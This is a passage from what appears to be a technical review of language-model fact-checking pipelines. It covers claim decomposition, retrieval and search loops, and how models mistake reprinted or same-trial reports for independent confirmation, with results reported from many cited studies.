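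Implied parts are even easier to miss because no words in the claim point to them. The Connery claim, for example, doesn't mention a source, but its verdict depends on one. When Shukla and colleagues ran RAV's question writer on AVeriTeC, a language model judge rated the questions 82.6% for relevance but only 37.6% for coverage of the annotators' questions. A pipeline that plans as it goes has a better chance of finding an implied question, since the evidence may suggest it.

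Splitting a claim into a complete list of true parts can still miss what makes it misleading, because readers may infer something that none of the parts states. A post in Shukla and colleagues' PolitiFact data showed a vehicle crushed under a large truck and warned drivers to remember, before cutting in front of such a truck, that the wreck was once a pickup. The photo was real and the wreck had been a pickup, but its driver hadn't caused the crash by cutting in. One truck had hit another from behind, and the second then drove over the pickup. PolitiFact rated the claim mostly false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, treats misleading implications of this kind as a limit of such methods.

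### Putting the parts back together

The simplest way to combine the parts is to accept a claim only if every part is true. The extended version of TRUST Agents uses a logical formula that also allows "or", which requires at least one true part, and "not", which reverses a label. The system turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". If a part is uncertain, the whole claim may become uncertain.

The rule for "if" works better in logic than in politics. For example, it makes the claim "if a city bans cars from its centre, shops there will close" true for any city that has never banned cars, because "not A" holds, even though we have learned nothing about shops.

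Gaddam and colleagues tested the system on LIAR, a dataset of short political statements. It answered "uncertain" for about 82% of them, compared with roughly 70% for the simpler version without splitting. The system's accuracy was 49.5% if "uncertain" counted as false and 52.0% if it counted as true. A small OpenAI model judging the claims directly reached 58.0%, and BERT, an older language model trained on the dataset, reached 65.2%. The version with splitting also added a jury of agents, so the extra abstentions can't all be due to the formula. It gave too few definite verdicts for the test to show much about whether following a claim's logic improves them.

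Negation causes errors even without a formula. RAV checked a claim that George Brown began leading Canada's Liberal Party on 1 July 1867 although he did not officially hold the title. One question asked whether he officially held the title. The answering agent replied no, which agrees with the claim, but the labelling agent counted the reply as a refutation. The other question left out the word "officially" and asked whether Brown began his leadership that day, and the answer was again no. The verdict would therefore still have been wrong if the first reply had been labelled correctly.

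The splitting agent can reverse a claim's meaning. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model received the false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It wrote four parts, each a statement that one of the men did *not* found one of the institutions. All four are true, so a checker that judged every part correctly would accept the original false claim.

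### The arithmetic of four parts

Errors build up even when the split is perfect. Suppose a claim has four parts and an agent judges each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the claim counts as true only when every part does, the chances of accepting it are:

all four parts true: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

one part false: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073

The checker therefore rejects about 34% of true claims but accepts only about 7% of claims with one false part.

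A majority vote among the parts has the opposite weakness. If three "true" labels out of four are enough, the checker rejects only 5% of true claims, but it accepts 75% of claims with one false part, usually after correctly labeling three parts true and one false. TRUST Agents falls back on a majority vote when it can't parse its own formula. *CREDENCE* (2026), which describes another splitting method, gives both rules for the same experiment: in one place the verdict is the majority label, and in another a single refuted part refutes the whole claim.

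Correlated errors can raise or lower these figures, depending on how the errors cluster. The middle column below shows an extreme case in which the agent judges all four parts correctly 90% of the time and all four wrongly the other 10%.

| Claim | Wrong verdicts: every part must hold, independent errors | Wrong verdicts: every part must hold, errors always together | Wrong verdicts: majority of parts, independent errors |
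|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts true | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| One part false | 7% | 0% | 75% |
| All four parts false | 0.01% | 10% | 0.4% |

When errors occur together, fewer true claims fail because the mistakes fall on the same claims. The middle row has a zero because whenever the agent accepts the false part, it also rejects the three true ones. In practice, errors may tend in one direction. If a bad source supports everything in a claim, the agent may accept every part, and claims with one false part can then pass up to 10% of the time.

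The bottom row matters most for hoaxes. With independent errors, a wholly false claim passes one time in 10,000, but if one misleading page supplies the answer to every question, the claim can pass one time in ten. JoBlo's retelling of the Connery letter, for example, would have confirmed every detail of the story. Splitting also gives some protection against planted evidence, because a wholly false claim passes only if every answer is wrong, but this depends on the attacker being unable to corrupt all the answers.

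An agent that isn't sure about part of a claim can limit the damage by abstaining. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) found that abstaining did significantly less harm to the final verdict than a confident wrong label. For claims about figures, software can replace some of the agent's judgement. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which takes numbers from company filings and passes the claim to a program that checks the arithmetic and logic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

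### Whether splitting helps

Reported gains from splitting range from large to none. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting claims about numbers raised macro-F1 by 31.6%. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change when GPT-4 did the checking and mixed results with smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost.

Hu and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by testing three ways of splitting on four datasets. They used three checkers: AlignScore (generally the weakest), MiniCheck's own model, and GPT-4o-mini. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the score without splitting, then the range across the three splitting methods.

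| Texts (average length) | AlignScore | MiniCheck | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WICE, Wikipedia claims (34 tokens) | 54.8; 52.2–56.9 | 80.0; 71.1–76.8 | not tested |
| ClaimDecomp, political claims (36 tokens) | 51.4; 53.9–56.5 | 59.5; 56.7–59.3 | 58.4; 58.1–59.4 |
| FELM, ChatGPT answers (67 tokens) | 50.9; 51.0–56.1 | 56.8; 56.3–59.0 | 65.3; 57.9–67.3 |
| BingChat, chatbot answers (352 tokens) | 50.2; 51.8–54.6 | 52.2; 50.5–56.9 | 54.6; 49.6–55.9 |

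Splitting claims nearly always helped AlignScore, which performed close to chance without it. Splitting made MiniCheck worse on short claims, especially on WICE, where MiniCheck was already good. With GPT-4o-mini, the result depended on the splitting method. The worst result came from FactScore, which aims for the smallest possible facts and split the BingChat answers into an average of 58 parts. GPT-4o-mini recognised 84% of the supported answers when it read them whole, but only 17% after they were split. The four-part calculation shows how this can happen. Hu and colleagues combined the scores with a harmonic mean, an average that a few very low scores pull down sharply, and an answer with 58 parts has many chances to get a low score.

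They describe the trade-off with a formula:

gain from splitting = A(part) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on a text of that difficulty, E is the loss from bad splits and from many separate searches, and e is the loss from one search. Suppose E is 15% and e is 5%. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 70% on the whole claim to 85% on its parts gains about 6 points from splitting. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 88% to 92% loses about 5 points. Hu and colleagues didn't measure E and e separately, so the formula explains the pattern but can't predict the result for a new system.

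One experiment tested the effect of difficulty by joining one to nine sentences from the BingChat answers and splitting each resulting text into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

*Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) checks claims without splitting them. Its pipeline finds up to three names in the claim, retrieves Wikipedia passages about each, and condenses them into one paragraph relevant to the whole claim. A model then outputs a verdict with a confidence level, and reassesses the claim if the confidence is low. The paper compares this pipeline with four methods that reason through sub-claims or intermediate questions, all running on the same model. On HOVER claims that need two articles,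 the best of these methods scored higher, with a macro-F1 of 71.8 against the pipeline's 69.3. The pipeline scored highest on claims that need three articles (64.0 against 62.0) and four (61.0 against 59.2), and on FEVEROUS-S, a simplified version of FEVEROUS (72.6 against 68.6).

Hu and colleagues found instead that splitting helps most with complex texts, but the two papers mean different things by complexity. Hu and colleagues lengthened their texts by adding sentences that a checker can mostly judge separately. HOVER's harder claims are chains, in which one fact identifies the person or thing that the next is about, and a bad split breaks the chain. For a claim about an actor in the film *East/West*, one splitting method brought in an unrelated man called John Hanson and continued from that mistake. RAV's good results on HOVER suggest that splitting can handle chains if the system asks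 each question only after answering the previous one.

Sun and colleagues' comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because their pipeline condenses the evidence and reconsiders doubtful verdicts, which a splitting pipeline could do too. Without the condensing step, their pipeline scored below the best competing method on all three groups of HOVER claims.

Akhter and colleagues tested another condition by keeping the split the same and changing only the evidence. They divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had annotators mark the sentences relevant to each part. Splitting significantly improved verdicts when each part came with its own sentences, but didn't help and often did harm when every part came with the same full set of articles. To get this benefit, a working pipeline has to find the relevant sentences itself, because nobody marks them in advance.

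Splitting therefore helps most when the checker is weaker, the text is long and made of separate statements, and the search finds specific evidence for each statement. A strong model checking one short claim has less to gain. *QuanTemp* found a large improvement from splitting claims about numbers, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) later found that splitting such claims made verdicts worse. Some sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the main fact. The system also sampled several lines of reasoning for each claim, which already covered the different aspects that splitting is supposed to bring out.

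One remedy is to let the model decide whether to split. Hu and colleagues asked a model to review each split for errors and gave it the option of leaving the text whole. On FELM, this raised balanced accuracy with FactScore's splits and GPT-4o-mini from 57.9% to 67.0%. That is slightly above the 65.3% the same checker had reached without splitting.

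## Finding evidence, and the effects of poor evidence

A search agent starts by writing a query for the sub-claim or question it receives. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) told their query-writing model to include concrete facts such as dates and names, use phrases likely to occur in news reports or government releases, and add enough context to exclude similarly named people and events.

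Vague search queries reduce accuracy. In *MERMAID*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) removed the agent that restates a claim as who did what to whom. The remaining agent's searches were often too general, and macro-F1 fell by 0.03 on each of three test sets.

### Matching words and matching meaning

Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query, and gives rare words more weight. The basic method, TF-IDF, scores each word like this:

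weight = times the word occurs in the passage × log(all passages / passages containing the word)

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, of which 10 contain "Connery" and 1,000 contain "letter". With base-10 logarithms, each use of "Connery" adds 3 points to a passage's score and each use of "letter" adds 1. BM25, a common refinement, gives less credit for repetition and lowers the scores of long documents. At typical settings, ten uses of a word in a passage of average length count 2.2 times as much as one use.

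Search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This search can match "inhibits" with "suppresses", which keyword search misses, but it may also return pages on the right subject that lack the fact in question.

Neither searching by meaning nor matching shared words with TF-IDF is always better. Usmanova and colleagues compared the two on several datasets in August 2026. On SciFact, which pairs expert-written claims with biomedical abstracts, a search by meaning found 73% of the right abstracts in its top five results, and TF-IDF found 22%. On AVeriTeC, the same search found 7.5% of the evidence and TF-IDF found 12.6%. The AVeriTeC result needs some caution because the test counted a document as right if its wording overlapped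 enough with the annotators' questions and answers, which favours TF-IDF.

Both methods did poorly on ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with 394,269 scientific abstracts. A post about vanishing ice caps, written in slang with a hashtag, shared no words with the abstract that supported it, and the search returned an abstract about sea-surface temperature instead.

HerO 2 tries to close such gaps by searching with an invented fact-checking article, which resembles a real article more than a short claim does. But *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) suggests that this works mainly when the model already knows the answer. For 28 to 84% of claims, depending on the model, dataset and method, the invented text contained statements that followed from the right evidence. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, results were much better on those claims than on the rest, where using an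 invented text was usually worse than using none. The method may therefore work poorly on new claims, since no model can remember their answers.

### AIC CTU and HerO 2

AIC CTU, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, came first in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, and HerO 2 came second. The rules allowed only open models, one graphics card with 23 GB of memory and an average of one minute per claim. The organisers supplied the web documents, so neither system had to search the live web.

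Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, describe a pipeline with very few steps. It cuts the documents into chunks of up to 2,048 characters, finds the 40 chunks closest in meaning to the claim, and keeps 10 of them. It picks these one at a time, using a rule that rewards relevance and penalises repetition:

score = 0.75 × similarity to the claim − 0.25 × similarity to the closest chunk already chosen

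Suppose the rule has already picked one retelling of the Connery letter. A second retelling has a similarity of 0.90 to the claim and 0.95 to the first retelling, so it scores 0.44. A page about Scoopertino's satire has a similarity of 0.75 to the claim and 0.40 to the first retelling, so it scores 0.46 and is picked instead. However, the rule only compares texts and ignores where a story came from.

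The system then adds back the text before and after each chosen chunk, which brings the total to about 60,000 characters, or 33 pages. Qwen3 14B, a fairly small open model, reads all of it in a single call. It writes up to ten questions, answers each one, citing a source by number, and rates its agreement with each of the four possible verdicts from 1 to 5. The highest-rated verdict becomes the final one.

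HerO 2 splits the work into smaller steps. One model writes the imaginary article, and the system retrieves the ten closest documents. A second model condenses each document into a paragraph, writes a question about it and rewrites the paragraph as an answer. A third model reads the ten question-answer pairs and chooses the verdict. HerO 2 took 29 seconds per claim, compared with 54 for AIC CTU.

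Ullrich and Drchal attribute their success mainly to giving the model long stretches of text instead of single sentences. The tests in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* support this. Ten sentences retrieved by HerO 2 covered 37% of the facts in the annotators' evidence, while ten whole documents covered 52%. Summarizing those documents lowered coverage to 49%, and rewriting the summaries as answers raised it to 56%. The drawback is that HerO 2's verdict model receives only the rewritten summaries, whereas AIC CTU's model receives the original text.

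### Searching in rounds

Both designs retrieve once, so they can't search further if the ten documents lack the evidence needed. Other systems, such as DEFAME, let the verifier request more evidence. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reduces this loop to one repeated decision. A model reads the claim and any evidence found so far, then either writes another query or gives a final answer of "true" or "false". Each search adds the short snippets from Google's results page, not the text of the linked pages. If the model is still unsure when it reaches the step limit, it has to choose "true" or "false".

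FIRE's main advantage was lower cost. On 559 claims, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, it cost $0.14 for the model and $0.20 for searches. SAFE, an earlier system that always runs a fixed number of searches, cost $0.43 and $2.93. The paper's headline savings of 7.6 times for the model and 16.5 times for search are averages over several other systems. Compared with SAFE alone, the model saving was about threefold. Accuracy hardly changed. With GPT-4o, FIRE led on 7 of 18 measures and SAFE on 6.

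Much of the saving came from not searching at all. On BingCheck, a set of claims from chatbot answers, GPT-4o-mini judged most claims from memory. GPT-4o detected false claims there slightly better without search (an F1 of 0.71) than with it (0.68). But these claims were largely common knowledge. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) argues that a model should defer to the evidence on events after its training cutoff. A loop that searches only when the model's confidence is low could confirm the outdated claim that Alex Chriss runs PayPal without searching.

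Xie and colleagues also examined 135 wrong verdicts from FIRE. They traced 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence, 16 to false memories in the model, and 44 to faults in the datasets, such as wrong labels and fragments that weren't claims.

MERMAID adds a memory that lasts from one claim to the next. Its first agent identifies the people and things in a claim, and the system looks up evidence that it stored under those names earlier. A second agent starts from this evidence and searches for more if necessary, for up to five steps. The system then stores any new evidence. With GPT-5-mini, the memory cut the number of searches and other tool calls from 1,840 to 948 across five datasets, and macro-F1 rose by between 0.02 and 0.06.

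The stored evidence also helped other models. Cao and colleagues gave a small Llama model the memory that GPT-5-mini had built and switched off its search tools. The Llama model's macro-F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.65.

But MERMAID's memory can also pass on bad evidence. After each claim, MERMAID tends to keep the evidence behind its verdict, so it is likely to keep a page that caused a wrong verdict. It records when it found each item, but it ranks items for recall by shared words and meaning, not by age or reliability. An old article naming Chriss as chief executive could therefore come back for every later claim about PayPal. Cao and colleagues didn't test the memory with false or outdated entries, so nobody knows how often a fresh search would correct them.

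Average accuracy might not reveal the problem with reusing a search result. Suppose 20 claims depend on the same fact, and each search has a 5% chance of returning a wrong page. If the system runs an independent search for each claim, it makes one error on average. If it searches once and reuses the result, it makes no errors 95% of the time and 20 errors the other 5%. The average is still one error, but in the bad case a newsroom would publish 20 wrong checks that are consistent with each other.

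### Training one model for every stage

The systems so far rely mostly on instructions, or on models trained for a single step. ProFact, which Yang and colleagues built, trains one model to write the questions, search, answer and give the verdict. The model makes eight attempts at each training claim. Each attempt earns points for questions that resemble the annotators', for answers that resemble theirs, and for the right verdict. The training method then compares the attempts with one another:

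advantage = (points for this attempt − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

If the average is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.4, an attempt with 1.8 points has an advantage of +1, so training makes its steps more likely. An attempt with 0.8 points has an advantage of −1.5, so training makes its steps less likely.

On AVeriTeC, ProFact was right on 68.8 to 70.3% of claims with four small models, compared with 61.0 to 69.2% for the original HerO. The smallest model gained almost 8 points and the largest only 1. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, accuracy fell to between 62.8 and 66.0%, which suggests that knowing whether a verdict is right gives too little information about which earlier step was at fault. ProFact was also much faster than InFact, taking 7 to 22 seconds per claim compared with 16 to 288. But it was trained on AVeriTeC's annotations and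 tested on the same dataset, so these results don't show whether it would search as well on other subjects.

### What better evidence is worth

Usmanova and colleagues tested whether fact-checking systems carry over in this way by running nine checkers on four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateCheck and ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims to check against Wikipedia. The checkers were a random guesser, two classifiers that count words, two older language models trained on each dataset, two Llama 3.1 models, AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, another system from the 2025 competition. The classifiers and the older models received only the claim. The Llama models ran with and without evidence from a keyword search. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

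| Checker | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | no | 27.9 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 24.2 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | no | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Word counts (BM25) | no | 54.8 | 45.7 | 57.5 | 44.5 |
| DistilRoBERTa | no | 56.2 | 45.6 | 61.7 | 43.0 |
| Longformer | no | 57.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 8B | no | 31.0 | 46.0 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
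| Llama 8B | yes | 52.6 | 46.3 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Llama 70B | no | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 70B | yes | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| SANCTUARY | yes | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | yes | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

No system was best on every dataset. SANCTUARY was best on AVeriTeC and SciFact, but on ClimateCheck it was more than 20 points behind a classifier that only counted the words in the claim. Counting words can't establish whether a claim is true, so the classifier's success means that ClimateCheck's true and false claims differ in their wording. The gaps between systems on ClimateFEVER are too small to mean much. Two language models reviewed 40 errors from across the datasets, and both classified 38% as mistakes in the answer key or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues advise against relying on differences of less than 5 points.

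Retrieved evidence helped both Llama models on AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER and made almost no difference on SciFact. On ClimateCheck it lowered their accuracy by 24 and 19 points. The models scored 14 to 22 points higher with gold evidence, which the annotators selected, than with retrieved evidence, so Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

The ClimateCheck figures suggest that poor evidence only partly explains why the models scored lower with evidence than without it. Gold evidence added 14 points for the smaller Llama and 15 for the larger one, which would bring them to roughly 42% and 50%, still below their scores with no evidence. Either the models had trouble applying a formal abstract to an informal post, or they lost the advantage of guessing from the wording. On AVeriTeC, the gold evidence consists of questions and answers that the annotators wrote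 while checking the claim. These are easier to use than a web page, so a better search engine alone might not produce the whole gain from gold evidence.

The study says little about the best systems available in 2026. AIC CTU and SANCTUARY had to meet the competition's limits on memory and time, and the Llama models date from 2024. A smaller test in the same paper used Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer Anthropic model:

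| What the model received | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Passages from one keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| A loop like FIRE's | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Using a stronger model did not protect against poor evidence. The drop from 81.0% to 38.1% may exaggerate the harm, though, because the model could have remembered many of AVeriTeC's verdicts from training. Also, a careful checker that receives three irrelevant passages ought to answer "not enough evidence", which the benchmark usually marks as wrong. The loop triggered a second search for only 16 of the 63 claims, and that search used the same collection and the same kind of keyword method.

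### Breaking news

Sometimes the right evidence doesn't exist yet. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a model write 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and people then checked the claims. They tested other models with the evidence available by three days before the event, by the day itself, and by three days after. At the earliest cutoff, 3,698 of the claims were impossible to decide, so the right answer was "ambiguous". That number fell to 1,598 on the day of the event and 1,489 three days later, when most of the remaining claims were ambiguous by design.

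| Model | Three days before | On the day | Three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.7% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82.8% | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| Always answering "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 36.4% | 33.9% |

Llama 3.3 70B guessed "real" or "fake" about events that hadn't happened. Xu and colleagues praise Llama 3.1 8B for recognising uncertainty, but its accuracy fell as evidence came in, so it may have been cautious about everything. GPT-5.2 adjusted better to new evidence. At the earliest point, though, none of the 18 models in the main test did better than always answering "ambiguous". The models received only the titles, sources and dates of web pages, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done with full articles.

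### Unreadable pages and empty searches

A working agent often has little more than a title too. Many paywalls let it read only the headline and opening lines, and some sites block automated visitors, as DiResta found with election offices. Downloads of open pages can also fail. When DeVerna and Yan downloaded about 25,000 fact-checks from PolitiFact's site, 148 came back empty and 12 had fewer than 200 characters. They removed these, but a pipeline that doesn't check for empty text may treat such a page as one it has read and found unhelpful. Niwa and colleagues left out PDF files, which many public bodies use to publish their reports and statistics.

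A search can also return many readable pages that don't contain the answer. Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about Japanese rumours. They found an average of 9.4 pages per claim from sources they considered accountable, and only two claims had none. Annotators still labelled 29% of the claims "not enough information". Source filters, which RealTiCheck also uses, exclude unreliable pages but can't supply missing facts.

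The checker can then report "false" when it has only failed to find evidence. Ullrich and Drchal print their model's reasoning about a claim that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 after Imran Khan criticised President Macron. The first sources the model went through covered the diplomatic row but didn't mention those numbers. The numbers could have been invented, or they could be true and those articles left them out.

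Models are bad at distinguishing refuted claims from those without enough evidence. In Usmanova and colleagues' tests on AVeriTeC, no checker had an F1 above 0.27 for "not enough evidence". When given no evidence, Llama 70B labelled more than 85% of ClimateFEVER's claims as refuted, although fewer than 20% were. FIRE and MERMAID can't abstain, since they must end with a definite answer.

Silence can still count against a claim if a search would probably have found something:

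odds that the claim is true after an empty search = odds before × (chance of an empty search if true / chance of an empty search if false)

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a search for evidence always finds nothing if the claim is false. If the claim is that a prime minister has resigned, a search would find reports of a real resignation perhaps 95% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to about 5%, and "refuted" is a reasonable verdict. If the claim is about a village council's vote, and the only record is a PDF that the agent can't open, the search might find nothing 90% of the time even if the claim is true. The probability then falls only to about 47%, and the checker should abstain. To tell these cases apart, the judging agent needs a list of the pages the search agent failed to open, as well as the evidence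 it found.

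## Circular sourcing: copies counted as separate confirmations

The odds formula for an empty search also applies to the reports a search finds. Each report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by how much more likely the report is to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Five independent reports raise them much further:

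1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, or odds of 27 to 1, about 96%

Now suppose that one outlet did the reporting and the other four reprinted its article without checking. Once the first article exists, the reprints are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so they leave its probability at 25%. A checker that counts the five articles as independent confirmations would be almost certain of the claim, even though it is probably false.

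Some copies provide weak evidence for a claim. If each of the four editors makes a phone call before reprinting the story, and the call stops one false story in five and no true ones, a reprint is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. If the calls are independent, the four reprints together raise the probability that the claim is true from 25% to about 45%. How strongly a reprint supports the claim therefore depends on how much checking the outlet did, which the article rarely shows.

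### Copying in the news

To find out how common copying is, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, took a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. They broke the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and compared articles from different outlets:

overlap = sequences in both articles / sequences in either article

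If two articles have 300 sequences each and share 250 of them, their overlap is 250/350, or 0.71. Articles with an overlap of about 0.6 or more counted as near-copies. By this test, 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of copies involved only two outlets, but 165 groups had more than ten.

An AI assistant drafted labels for 150 of the matching pairs, and two of the researchers checked a subset blind. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news agency story. Another 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 from licensed content such as columns, and 8 from a shared press release, and one was republished by an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by login pages and other standard text. Removing such text before the comparison cut false matches to about 3% and left the overall share at 18.9%.

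The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so lacked the matching articles for many copies. The method also misses rewritten articles. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, it didn't link any rewrite to its original. The sampled articles were published before language models made such rewriting easy, so today's news may contain much copying that a word comparison can't detect.

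### Judges that count reprints

Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models notice copying. They wrote 80 false statements about invented people, put them into reports from invented outlets, and asked four models whether each statement was true. The reports were the models' only evidence, and without any report the models accepted at most 1% of the statements. The table shows the share of false statements each model accepted.

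| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
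| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Showing three reprints instead of one report raised acceptance of the lies from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. A judge would behave this way if it counted reprints as independent reports. With the odds used above, a claim has a 25% probability of being true after one report and 75% after three independent ones. Both models also responded to the number of outlets. Llama accepted none of the lies when all three copies came from one outlet. But identical text under several outlets' names is usually an agency story, so the different names don't make the copies independent. Ten copies persuaded both models less often than three did, and the length of the prompt doesn't explain phi4's drop.

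When phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, it still accepted 33% of the lies after one report and 96% after three copies, so the forced choice between true and false doesn't explain the effect either.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but it accepted every lie that came in three different wordings. This is a problem for pipelines such as AIC CTU and TRUST Agents, which favour variety among the passages they select and so tend to drop word-for-word copies but keep rewrites.

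A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one agency story made no significant difference to Llama or phi4. With the note, Gemini Pro rejected every lie. This was an overreaction, because three reprints should count as one report, and Pro accepted 64% of the lies after one report. It also rejected every true statement about the invented people. It did better when it was allowed to answer "unsure", and gave that answer every time.

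A mistaken note could therefore lead a model to reject a true story. When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise any model's acceptance.

These models are small or, in Gemini's case, date from 2025, and each report was a single sentence about a person who doesn't exist. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current pipeline would accept a real hoax, but they show that telling a model about shared origins is an unreliable fix.

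### Repetition in other words

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested how repetition affects models' answers, using real web pages. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with an average of nine passages each. Naphade gave each model up to ten passages that opposed its initial answer, either separate documents or rewordings of a single document. The table shows how often the models changed their answers on 200 questions, and how many passages that took on average.

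| Model | Changed by separate documents | Changed by rewordings | Separate documents needed | Rewordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Rewordings changed more answers than separate documents did in all four models, though they needed more passages to do so. For Llama, separate documents were more persuasive when the model saw only one or two passages, but rewordings became more persuasive as the number grew. A pipeline that gives its judge ten passages is thus more exposed to repetition than one that gives it two.

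The gap may be partly due to the quality of the writing, since clean prose could be more convincing than raw text, whatever its origin. An OpenAI model produced the rewordings, while the separate documents were raw extracts from web pages. One published example of these extracts is just an entry from a list of references.

Opposing evidence reduced the effect. When Llama began with one passage on each side, it changed its answer less often, and rewordings lost influence faster than separate documents did. In some of the smaller models, rewordings still had more influence than separate documents. Naphade recommends searching specifically for dissenting documents. A query that only restates the claim is unlikely to find them.

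Asking the model which document influenced its answer is not much help. Naphade had Llama name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions. Random guessing would have been right roughly 11% of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

### Several papers from one trial

Sources can share an origin even if nobody has copied anything. A single clinical trial may produce a main paper, then papers on side effects, particular groups of patients or longer-term results. Each contains something new, but they all use data from the same patients. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical research, therefore tells reviewers to link all reports of one study.

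Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models do the same. One case concerns erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. The model first receives the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to pick which of the two papers came from an independent study, it chose correctly in all 10 calls for each of three cases. In a separate task, one of the papers was added to the evidence, and the model had to judge the claim and mark whether the new paper was independent corroboration. It marked the later paper from the same trial as independent in all 15 calls. It recognised exact repeats as duplicates, so it went wrong only when the text was new.

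The fifteen-out-of-fifteen result comes from five repeated calls on each of three cases, and Krishna and colleagues rightly treat it as three cases. They also measured only whether the model called the paper independent, so the overall verdict might have been the same without that mistake.

In two later cases, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to zero, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, continued to make the error in every call.

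Even if a search agent correctly notes that two papers come from one trial, the adjudicator may still count them twice unless its instructions or input prevent it. Registration numbers identify many medical trials, but claims on the web have no comparable identifier.

### AI-written pages as evidence

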